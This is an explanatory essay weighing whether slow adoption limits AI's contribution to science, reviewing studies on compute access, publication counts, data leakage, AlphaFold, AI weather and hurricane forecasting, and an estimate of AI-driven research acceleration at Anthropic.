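A shortage of computing power limits scientists who train or adapt their own models. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, cite a survey by *Nature* in which only 10% of scientists had access to state-of-the-art hardware. They also report that African researchers may wait six days between attempts at a model, while researchers in rich countries wait half an hour. But a physicist who types a question into Claude needs only a browser, because the model runs on Anthropic's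 computers.

Much of the argument about academic computing is about researchers who study AI itself. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, for instance, warns that few universities can afford the fixed costs of modern AI. This matters much more to a machine-learning department that wants to compete with Google than to a chemistry department, unless the chemists need a specialised model that no company intends to build.

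### Data that nobody is paid to tidy

Channing and Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, argue that the main barriers to AI in science are social and institutional, even when they look technical. Their best example is scientific data. One project spent 329.5 hours harmonising nine files from a cancer imaging archive, nearly a working week per file, and found only 41 fields shared by three or more of the files. Every laboratory that wants to combine such data may have to repeat similar work.

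Their explanation is that universities hire and promote people for papers and give little credit for a well-documented dataset, even though it can stay useful for decades. They point to the protein-folding competition CASP as a better way to organise a field. Long before AlphaFold won it, CASP set a shared problem and scored every team's predictions by the same rules.

A coding agent could probably do much of the imaging project's tedious matching now, and as this work takes less effort, it matters less that nobody gets promoted for it. But AI can't recover information a laboratory never recorded. A microbiologist told Anthropic's interviewer about a bacterial strain whose cells had to reach a certain colour before the next step, a detail people seldom write down. A better model also can't make a group share data it prefers to keep.

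Channing and Ghosh illustrate their argument well, but they don't measure how much any of these barriers slows research. Without such an estimate, it is hard to say whether a science ministry should pay people to curate data or buy better computers.

### Rules and confidentiality

Many journals limit the use of AI in peer review, but these limits seem to prevent little of it. Xu reported that many scientists in OpenAI's study had ChatGPT assess manuscripts. Some may have been checking their own drafts or reviewing for a journal that allows it, but probably not all of them.

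Confidential data is a firmer limit for the scientists it affects. One medical scientist at a company told Anthropic that they did not trust AI enough to share their data with it, and researchers doing classified work described many security rules. According to Lab Manager, a third of corporate researchers in a survey by the publisher Elsevier had not used AI for work, and the main obstacles included training and governance.

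However, only ten of the 210 programmers who avoided AI mentioned privacy. Privacy concerns can also be addressed without better AI. A university can sign a contract that forbids an AI company to train on its data, and OpenAI's academic programme already excludes such training by default. A laboratory can also run an open model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the lab. Trišović and colleagues found that 78% of the models scientists adopted were open, but the strongest models usually aren't.

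### What happens when access is free

The best way to test whether an obstacle keeps scientists from using AI is to remove it for some of them, chosen at random, and see what they do. Lyttelton and colleagues tested price this way in a two-month trial of free access to Claude Code.

If free access put nobody off using AI, their figures imply that it led about one in nine of the people who would otherwise have done without AI for data analysis to use it. For robustness checks, the share was about one in seven. Price was evidently an obstacle for a minority. Two months is a short time to change how one works, so the effect might grow, but it might also fade as the novelty wears off. A second group with both access and training would have shown whether a lack of skills held back the rest.

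OpenAI is now removing the same obstacle on a much larger scale. In July 2026 it promised 100,000 academic researchers free access through 2027, along with training and specialists to help fit the tools into their work. The programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the limit to 200,000 people.

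The first wave of applications was for up to 65,000 places, but only 10,000 were available. This could mean that price had kept many scientists from using the best models, or only that people like getting an expensive product for free.

OpenAI filled those places by lottery. Liao and colleagues did not study the losers, who could have served as a comparison group until they got access themselves. That would have allowed only about three months for a comparison, because OpenAI announced that the next round would open on 23 November, first come, first served, and that qualifying people already on the waiting list would get instructions for activating their accounts before then. The comparison would also have measured the combined effect of access and training, because winners received both.

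Free access also doesn't determine how much work people hand over to AI. OpenAI found that among the top fifth of AI users in each field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% among other scientists. If each of these long tasks saved four hours of work and each remaining request saved 15 minutes, the long tasks would account for more than half of the work that heavy users delegated and a little over a third for everyone else.

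Governments have also begun to bet on adoption. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is working with OpenAI to bring OpenAI's most capable models to researchers at national laboratories and universities. Britain's AI for Science Strategy includes a national survey of how researchers use AI and what helps or hinders them. RAND's *AI in research* says the survey will collect data repeatedly, which should show whether old obstacles fade. But because adoption is already rising, a rise after a new policy won't prove that the policy worked.

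### Which obstacles would a better model remove?

The 210 scientists who told O'Brien and colleagues why they didn't program with AI gave 302 reasons in total. The table groups these reasons by what would have to change.

| Reason for not programming with AI | Mentions | Would a more capable model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| It wastes time, makes mistakes, or doesn't suit the scientist's software | 87 | Mostly |
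| There is no need for it, or little interest in it | 77 | Partly, if it can take on larger jobs |
| The scientist wants to learn or enjoys programming, or has ethical or privacy concerns | 109 | Mostly not |
| The scientist doesn't know the tools, lacks time to learn them, or can't get access | 29 | Partly, if it is easier to use |

Scientists complain about the tool three times as often as they cite a lack of knowledge, time or access. This supports Dwarkesh Patel's view that weak capability explains much of the slow uptake, at least for programming in the summer of 2025. The largest group, which includes scientists who object to how companies train their models, fits neither side of the argument well, because these scientists may understand the tools perfectly and agree that they work.

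Some of the 87 complaints probably belong in the last row. If only a fifth of researchers can write a prompt that works, many people will blame the model for a poor answer that a better prompt would have avoided. A model that understood clumsy prompts would fix this for everyone, without each researcher having to take a course.

Asking the same scientists again at the end of 2026 would help separate the two explanations. If the tools were the problem, most of those who complained about wasted time and bad code should have started using AI by then without any training. If they have tried a current model and still get poor results while colleagues with similar work do well, they probably need help using it.

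## Does using AI bring more discovery, or only more papers?

If adoption is the bottleneck, scientists who take up AI should discover more than they would have without it. They certainly publish more, by about 7% to 25% in stricter comparisons. Overall, scientists who use AI methods publish about three times as many papers a year as those who don't, but most of that gap comes from differences between the scientists who adopt AI and those who don't. It is much harder to tell whether the additional papers contain more discoveries.

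### Three times as many papers

The threefold figure comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. The team examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them. To find papers that used AI, the team trained BERT, a language model, on titles and abstracts, with papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand to check the results. The model scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 would mean it found every AI paper and flagged no others.

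The model identified 310,957 AI papers, 0.75% of the total. It defined "AI" broadly. One of the most common methods was principal component analysis, which statisticians have used to summarise data for about a century. Castro-Torres and colleagues list it as conventional statistics.

Scientists who had published at least one AI paper produced 3.02 times as many papers a year as the others and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

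A comparison like this would favour AI users even if AI had no effect. Suppose every paper had a 0.75% chance of being an AI paper. A scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of counting as an AI user, while a scientist with five papers would have a 4% chance. Scientists with large groups, good data and money for computers may also be the first to adopt AI.

Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with scientists who had similar records up to then but never used it. By their tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers a year and receiving 24.45% more citations. Matching scientists by their earlier records thus reduces the advantage in papers from about 200% to less than 10%. Even this smaller advantage may partly reflect selection, since scientists who take up AI in their third year may also be unusually ambitious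 or have just joined a better-equipped laboratory. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

AI papers also had about 19% fewer authors. If AI lets a smaller team produce an equally good paper, it raises research productivity in a way that a count of papers per scientist could miss. But computational projects may need fewer people than laboratory projects even without AI.

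### Do AI users study a narrower range of subjects?

The *Nature* study also reports that AI narrows what scientists study. Hao and colleagues used software to place papers in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, and measured the distance from each group's centre to its most remote paper. Over 1,000 draws, the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

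The main reason seems to be data. AI was more common in topics whose papers often mention data, and this link grew stronger with each generation of AI. A topic's funding and earlier citations made almost no difference. Hao and colleagues worry that scientists will crowd into subjects with plenty of data and neglect basic questions about the origins of natural phenomena.

Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, so their result can't establish that science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that share a method probably resemble each other anyway. A thousand biology papers that used electron microscopes might well look narrower than a thousand that didn't. It is also unclear how much a 4.63% narrowing matters. When they compared 252 subfields, the broader ones had no clear advantage in citations or in how far their papers changed the direction of later research.

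AI can also draw scientists to neglected subjects. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites Hill and Stein's finding that, after AlphaFold 2, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown. It also describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI with limited capabilities encourages incremental research by making it easier, while sufficiently capable AI encourages scientists to attempt something new. If Gans is right, more capable AI could reverse the narrowing of research.

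### LLMs and the flood of preprints

Most of the papers in the *Nature* study predate ChatGPT. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on LLMs. The study, published in *Science*, covers 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). The team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, compared the words in the two versions, and used the differences to flag later abstracts that an LLM had probably helped to write. They treated the month of an author's first flagged paper as the month of adoption.

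After adopting AI, authors posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN, relative to similar authors with no flagged papers. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who posted 89.3% more on bioRxiv. Authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries posted between 23.7% and 46.2% more. This pattern makes sense if the effort of writing in a second language had been slowing many scientists down.

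LLMs also made good prose a worse guide to good research. Among papers with no sign of LLM use, those written in more complex language were more likely to get into a journal or conference, but among LLM-assisted papers, they were less likely to. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. LLM-assisted papers aren't necessarily worse on average, but referees have a harder job now that polished writing no longer indicates careful work.

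The study found no sign that LLMs steer scientists towards famous papers. Adopters cited more books, more recent work and slightly less-cited work than before. This is some evidence against a general narrowing of research, although scientists can read more widely and still work on the same problems as everyone else.

### A false gain from the way adoption was dated

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in these estimates. An author's first flagged paper is more likely to appear in a month when she posts several papers. The month before can't contain a flagged paper, so she tends to have posted fewer papers then.

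Suppose a detector flags 15% of papers at random, and an author's first flagged paper is taken as the start of her AI use. The month before that start can't contain a flagged paper, so her output in that month averages only 85% of normal. Her output in later months is normal, so it appears to rise by about 18% compared with the month before adoption.

To test this on real data, Renault and colleagues replaced the LLM detector with a search for the ordinary words "data", "paper" and "find". Output appeared to rise after "adoption" by about as much as with the real detector. Random flags produced a slightly smaller rise.

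In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied that the flaw is real but explains only part of the gain. Their detector flagged 14.7% of papers at its looser setting. By Renault and colleagues' formula, that rate would create a false gain of about 17%, nearly half of the 36.2% originally reported for arXiv.

The reply also reports results from methods that avoid the flaw. One method identified adopters from their 2023 papers, then compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, though non-adopters may have shared some of this growth. Another method compared new adopters with authors who had no flagged papers so far, and found a gain of about 7%. This probably understates the difference, because some of those authors adopted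 later and would have shared in any benefit. The same methods found no such gain in data from before ChatGPT.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that none of this removes the problem of selection. A scientist who has just finished three projects has a good reason to start using ChatGPT, because she has three papers to write. She would probably have published more than usual that year even without it.

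In the social and behavioural sciences, *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) estimates that researchers who wrote with AI gained about 0.46 peer-reviewed papers each per year, while the average standing of the journals they published in rose by only about 1%. Judged by journal standing, which is a crude measure of what a paper discovered, they produced more papers of about the same quality.

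### Using a model or adapting it

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared about 698,000 papers that used AI with 430,000 that did not. It gave each paper two creativity scores, each combining citations with a different measure of originality. A paper rated higher on the first measure if it cited journals that are rarely cited together, and on the second if it introduced a phrase that later papers reused. AI papers were about 5 to 12 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity.

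The differences varied with whether the scientists had applied an existing AI model, modified one to suit their problem, or developed new AI methods. The last group was the smallest. The table gives the difference from papers without AI, in percentage points.

| What the scientists did | Chance of an unusual mix of references | Chance of introducing a phrase that others reuse | Chance of being among the most cited within ten years |
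|---|---|---|---|
| Applied an existing model | +19.1 | +2.3 | +8.7 |
| Adapted a model to their problem | +12.0 | +10.2 | +11.6 |
| Developed new AI methods | +10.3 | +7.3 | +8.6 |

The largest number in the table is probably the least meaningful. A biologist who uses an image-recognition model has to cite both biology and computer science, so her references will look unusual even if her finding is ordinary. Ding and colleagues concede that this effect may be largely mechanical. New phrases could have a similar explanation. Researchers often name the models they modify, and a name can count as a new phrase if other people use it.

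Selection is a problem here too. Ding and colleagues adjusted for each paper's broad field, year, team size and spread, and the length of its reference list or abstract, but not for who wrote it. If stronger scientists take up AI first, their AI papers will look more creative even if AI did not help. Comparing each scientist's AI papers with the same scientist's earlier work would remove much of this problem.

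Papers that adapt AI models do better on citations and new phrases, which is at least a reason to care about how deeply scientists use AI. Adapting a model takes more expertise than running one, so giving more scientists access to the same tools might not produce many such papers. Coding agents could change that by doing some of the technical work.

### The materials paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper that seemed to solve the problem of selection. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large American company that had given its 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, introducing it to teams in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The paper appeared to count discoveries in a laboratory, which none of the large studies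 of publications could do. Prominent economists praised it, and journalists and researchers cited it widely.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the research as a whole, and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. AI may still help materials scientists that much, but the best-known estimate of its effect on discovery now has no trustworthy data behind it. Many people relied on this one student's unpublished paper, which suggests that they had little other evidence.

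A large randomised experiment on AI in research addresses a much smaller question, whether feedback from an LLM leads scientists to revise their papers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 31,020 preprints posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024, chose about half at random, and emailed their authors feedback written by an LLM. Over the next month, these authors posted 12.55% more revised versions than the others. Few authors revise a preprint in any given month, so this is only about one additional revision for every 200 papers.

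The increase was clearest among less established authors and those outside English-speaking countries, much like the gain in preprints. But the other half of the authors got no email, so a reminder about their paper might have had some of the same effect. And a revision can improve a paper without making its finding more important.

### Why more papers might slow science down

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more papers could even do harm. They describe a "production-progress paradox" in which the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed by every measure they could find. For example, when Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, they rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although research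 by then had far more people and money.

One explanation Narayanan and Kapoor discuss for why progress has slowed is that scientists can read only so much. When too many papers appear, readers turn to the famous ones, and an author with an unfamiliar idea is likely to go unnoticed. Universities also promote people for publishing papers, so a safe project that produces three is better for a career than a risky one that may produce none. If this is why progress has slowed, a tool that makes papers easier to produce will slow it further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore write that AI adoption "is not the bottleneck".

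They also fear that AI will keep bad theories in use. Astronomers who thought the planets circled the Earth could predict their positions very well, because they added small circles called epicycles to the orbits whenever a prediction failed. Better predictions would not have led them to put the Sun at the centre. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a modern parallel, in which researchers trained an AI model on 10 million planetary orbits. The model became excellent at predicting orbits without learning the law of gravity.

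This is a stronger argument against relying on predictive models alone than against AI in general. A scientist can also use an LLM to look for a simpler theory, and use a good predictive model to find the cases her theory gets wrong.

### Data leakage

Some papers that use AI are mistaken, often because of data leakage. Leakage makes a model look better than it is, because its test accidentally includes information the model wouldn't have in real use or is otherwise easier than real use.

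Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, ten from each of 100 patients, and a researcher wants a model that detects a disease. She trains it on 800 scans chosen at random and tests it on the other 200. Nearly every patient in the test also has scans in the training set, so the model can do well by recognising a patient's anatomy and repeating the diagnosis. It might classify 95% of the test scans correctly but only 60% of scans from new patients. The researcher should have trained it on the scans from 80 patients and tested it on the scans from the other 20.

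*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives a real case of this mistake in research on tissue samples. In another case, researchers tried to predict high blood pressure using data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. When Kapoor and Narayanan rechecked research on predicting civil wars and corrected the leakage, complex machine-learning models did no better than a decades-old statistical method.

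Their 2023 paper counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024 their online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. That is far fewer than the 310,957 AI papers in the *Nature* study, but nobody has checked most of those for leakage. Twenty of the reviews on the list also give the number of papers they examined. Together, these reviews found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%.

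The rate across all of science is probably lower, because people tend to review a field when they already suspect trouble. An error of this kind also doesn't always make a paper's conclusion false. But suppose AI made scientists publish 10% more papers, and leakage made 11% of all their papers worthless, which is a fifth of the rate in these reviews. The field would then have slightly fewer sound papers than before.

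Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that papers using AI methods have substantially higher retraction rates than other papers, except in computer science and some other fields in the physical sciences and engineering. Part of the difference could come from readers checking AI papers more closely.

### Has progress really slowed?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every measure of progress has flaws. One study they cite counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. The share of disruptive papers has fallen, but this could happen simply because authors now cite more background literature. The measure doesn't even classify AlphaFold as disruptive. Hao and colleagues' finding that AI papers score lower than others on disruption may have the same weakness.

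Nobel Prizes are hard to interpret too. In 1970, about 90% of prize-winning work was less than 20 years old, and by 2015 the share had fallen to 50%. Great discoveries may have become rarer, or the committees may be taking longer to recognise them.

Even if progress has slowed, AI's effect depends on why. The slowdown began long before LLMs, so it isn't evidence that they cause harm. If science slowed because it produces too many papers, AI could easily make things worse, but if it slowed because the remaining problems are harder, AI that can solve hard problems should help. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that harder problems explain much, because better tools and new fields keep making fresh discoveries possible. They cite economic evidence that it takes ever more researchers to sustain the same rate of improvement in computer chips or crop yields, but that evidence fits either explanation.

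Another reply is that AI's benefits will take time to appear, as Blekhman suggests by comparing it with the early decades of computing. A scientist who used an LLM to make a great discovery in 2024 might not win a Nobel Prize for it until the 2040s. Delay would be a less convincing explanation for a lack of improvement in measures that respond quickly, such as whether other laboratories can repeat a result. Researchers could already compare AI users with non-users on those measures.

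The age of the evidence matters more, because the preprints in the *Science* study end in June 2024, which predates models that reason at length before answering. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Could AI slow science?* objected that the essay is about the LLMs of July 2025, while the AI leaders it criticises are predicting what much better systems will do. This is a fair objection to using the essay as a forecast, but it does not support the claim that adoption is the bottleneck, because it assumes that the large gains will come from more capable AI.

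## What limited progress where AI was adopted quickly?

If slow adoption is the main thing holding AI back, research should speed up a great deal wherever nearly everyone has adopted AI. Protein scientists, weather forecasters and AI company staff all adopted it quickly. Protein scientists were then held up by slow experiments and by not knowing what many proteins do. Anthropic's researchers say they work about twelve times as fast with AI, but the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. Hurricane forecasting fits the adoption argument better, because forecasters had a more accurate prediction and didn't use it fully.

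### How biologists took up AlphaFold

Determining one protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In half a century, biologists had solved about 130,000 different structures, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of proteins with known amino acid sequences.

For most of that time, computer predictions were a poor substitute for experiments. The judges of the CASP competition treat a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to an experiment. Hill and Stein recount in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026) that winning teams' average scores rarely passed 40 through 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

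In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and a free database of 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins. A year later the database had more than 200 million. Biologists could look up a protein without installing or running anything, and by late 2025 Google DeepMind counted more than three million users in over 190 countries. That number includes people who looked up one protein once, so it is a poor measure of how much people used AlphaFold.

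Structural biologists' records are more informative. Most structural biologists use X-ray crystallography, in which they fire X-rays at a crystal of a protein and work out the protein's structure from the resulting pattern. The calculation is easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they could do this only if someone had already determined such a structure by experiment.

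Hill and Stein found that among crystal structures of proteins with no known relative, the share solved using the shortcut rose by 21 percentage points after July 2021, from just under half. By early 2024, AlphaFold had supplied the starting point for more than half of the structures with no close relative for which researchers used the shortcut and named their template. Specialists were therefore using AlphaFold routinely in less than three years, about as quickly as biologists took up CRISPR.

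Adoption was harder for some other scientists. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) notes that many experimenters without training in bioinformatics struggled to use such tools in their own research. Some laboratories solved this by hiring computer scientists. Cavalli, whose work Hill and Stein describe, found that protein-prediction laboratories run by life scientists hired more of them after the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018.

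It isn't clear whether AlphaFold mainly helped scientists who were already successful. According to Hill and Stein's summary of Yu (2026) in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it, and the citation gap between them and other researchers grew. But Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) found in *AI-qualizing Science* that AlphaFold benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities, judging by their share of papers in top journals. Both findings could be true if the most productive people at those universities gained the most.

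### Why experiments did not speed up

Hill and Stein counted the 61,638 protein structures that scientists solved by experiment between 2017 and early 2024. The rate hardly changed after AlphaFold's release, and if anything rose slightly. More than 60% of the structures near the end of the period came from data that scientists collected after the release, so they weren't just finishing old projects.

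AlphaFold speeds up a calculation that comes late in determining a protein's structure, after the biologist has made the protein, grown a crystal and taken it to a specialised X-ray facility. If growing crystals takes most of the effort, a quicker calculation won't produce many more structures. The steady count of structures fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the number of structural biologists and their funding also limit the total.

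More surprisingly, the count didn't fall. Leading journals kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate, so other scientists evidently still wanted them. This is evidence against another possible reason, that experts like doing the work they trained for even after it has lost much of its value.

AlphaFold's predictions also have limits. Hill and Stein cite an estimate, from a careful comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, that AlphaFold meaningfully misplaced about 10% of the amino acids in which it was "very confident". It also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a particular molecule is attached.

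Qian (2026), another study that Hill and Stein discuss, found that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts very well, especially those with little demand from other researchers. Hill and Stein found hardly any such shift overall, but Qian compared proteins within narrow classes, where a modest change is easier to detect. If Qian is right, some scientists now run their experiments on proteins for which a prediction would help least. This would raise research productivity without changing the number of structures.

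A count of experiments also misses AlphaFold's largest direct effect, because it leaves out cell biologists who look up a predicted structure and may no longer need an experimental one.

### New questions, but no sign of new drugs yet

Hill and Stein measured the effect on other research by comparing proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins that did not. AlphaFold added little information about the solved proteins and a great deal about the unsolved ones. If the new structures led to more papers, research on the unsolved proteins should have grown faster after 2021 than research on the solved ones.

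Research on previously unsolved proteins grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on solved proteins, depending on the measure and the year. For example, if the number of papers on solved proteins rose from 100 to 110, a relative increase of 20% would mean that the number on unsolved proteins rose from 100 to 132. Papers on previously unsolved proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, so it is a likely cause of the increase.

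However, this method doesn't show whether biologists did more research or only moved to different proteins. About 8% of the proteins already had a structure, and these averaged 9 to 18 times as many earlier papers as the unsolved ones, so each group accounted for very roughly half of the literature. If the total number of papers stayed the same, a 20% relative increase would mean that about 5% of papers had shifted from solved to unsolved proteins.

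Even a switch of that size can be valuable if scientists had been neglecting important proteins. For example, Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, whose role in reproduction was unknown. The team hypothesised that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, then confirmed this with experiments. Hill told Kellogg Insight that scientists in this position would once have had to wait and hope for someone else's breakthrough.

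*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026) also found that AlphaFold's predictions widened the range of proteins that scientists study. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found across AI papers therefore doesn't seem to apply to AlphaFold, which gave biologists information where they had little before.

Drug research has not followed so far. Hill and Stein examined a public database of tests of how well candidate drugs bind to proteins. They found no increase in tests on proteins with newly predicted structures in the first three years, though their estimates are imprecise. The database could also have missed a real increase, because companies keep much of this work secret.

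Knowing a protein's structure may not be enough to produce a drug quickly, as HIV drugs illustrate. When biologists solved the structure of an HIV protein in 1989, they had already shown that the virus needs it to reproduce. Chemists could then design molecules to block it, and the first such drug reached patients in 1995. That took six years in an emergency, while drugs usually take 10 to 15. At the same speed, a drug that began with AlphaFold's first database in 2021 would arrive in 2027.

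For many of the proteins in the AlphaFold database, nobody knows whether blocking them would treat a disease, and finding out takes experiments on cells and animals. Slow adoption by drug researchers is a less likely explanation for the lack of new tests, because chemists were designing drugs from protein structures decades before AlphaFold and needed little persuading that structures are useful.

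### Why weather forecasters trusted AI quickly

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them, which takes a supercomputer. An AI model learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over a few hours, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. It can produce a ten-day forecast in minutes on much less hardware.

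In 2022 and 2023, Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind published AI weather models, the best of which matched or beat leading conventional models on many measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which many national weather services rely on, ran the companies' models alongside its own. It also built an AI model and put it into daily operation in February 2025. The Centre reported that this model beat its conventional one by up to 20% on some measures, including predictions of tropical cyclone tracks.

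Two or three years is a short time for a cautious public institution to adopt a new method. The speed is probably due in large part to the fact that forecasts can be checked against the weather every day. A forecaster who predicts Thursday's weather on Monday knows by Thursday how far off she was. Over a month, she can compare two models on thousands of measurements from weather stations around the world. She can also test a new model on last year's weather, as long as its developers left that year out of the training data.

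Few scientists can check AI as easily as forecasters can. A biologist who wants to know whether AlphaFold predicted one protein's structure correctly may need a $100,000 experiment, and a social scientist may never find out whether an AI's explanation of a riot was correct. Forecasters could also run the new model alongside the old one. The cancer doctors who were slow to adopt better dose-finding trials could not do this, because each patient can receive only one dose at a time.

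Weather forecasting with AI still faces some older constraints. The European Centre's AI model needs an accurate starting description of today's weather, which the Centre makes by combining measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations with a conventional model. Gaps in those measurements limit the accuracy of any forecast. Small errors in the starting description also grow with time, so even a perfect model would become unreliable a few weeks ahead.

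### A better hurricane forecast, partly unused

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and the Center ranks the model among its best tools. But human forecasters still use their judgement to make the official forecast, based on several models.

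So far, that judgement has been less accurate than the DeepMind model alone. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, through 6 September, the model beat the Center's official five-day forecasts of storms' paths by up to 30%. If an official forecast missed a storm's position by 300 kilometres, an error 30% smaller would be 210 kilometres, a difference that could determine whether a city starts preparing to evacuate.

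The hurricane forecasters had the AI model's predictions, and copying its tracks would have made their official track forecasts more accurate on average. Such direct evidence that adopters could have gained more from AI is rare, because in most research nobody knows what a scientist would have achieved by relying more on it.

The 30% gap is the largest at any range, and it comes from a small sample. Forecasters issue a new prediction every six hours, but if a storm lasts seven days, only the nine they issue in the first two days can be scored at five days. All nine are about the same storm, so a few storms that happened to suit the model could have produced much of the gap. The timing of the model's runs also matters, because forecasters can't use a run that finishes after their deadline.

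Forecasters also have reasons not to follow a single model too closely. If the official track jumps towards Tampa in the morning and back towards New Orleans in the evening, people may stop trusting it. The Center therefore tends to change its forecast gradually, even though this makes it somewhat less accurate. A model that has learned from past storms may also fail on an unusual one, and it can't give forecasters a physical explanation to check. Averaging several models protects against a large error in any one of them, but the average can be less accurate than the best model when that model is much better than the others.

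The official forecast covers a storm's strength, rain and coastal flooding as well as its path. DeepMind's model was only about as accurate as the Center on strength, so forecasters lost no accuracy there by using their own judgement. Rain and coastal flooding depend on both local conditions and the storm's path.

These reasons justify some caution, but probably not a 30% gap if it lasts several seasons. The Center could give the model more weight without copying it, and its annual accuracy reports will make any remaining loss easy to see. The unused gain should therefore shrink even without a better model or a campaign to persuade forecasters. Getting people to act on a warning will take longer, because evacuation depends on roads, shelters, money and trust.

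### Anthropic's researchers and a doubling of progress

Employees of AI companies can use models before the public does, seldom need persuading to try them, and have the expertise to adapt them to their own work.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied one such company, Anthropic, from August to October 2026. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

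The estimate relies partly on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This could mean that the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

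METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. But the index measures performance on well-specified tasks, not discoveries in AI research.

Use of AI inside Anthropic grew as the tools became more capable. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality. Output began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Engineers surely also learned from experience, but the timing suggests that they handed over more work when AI could do more.

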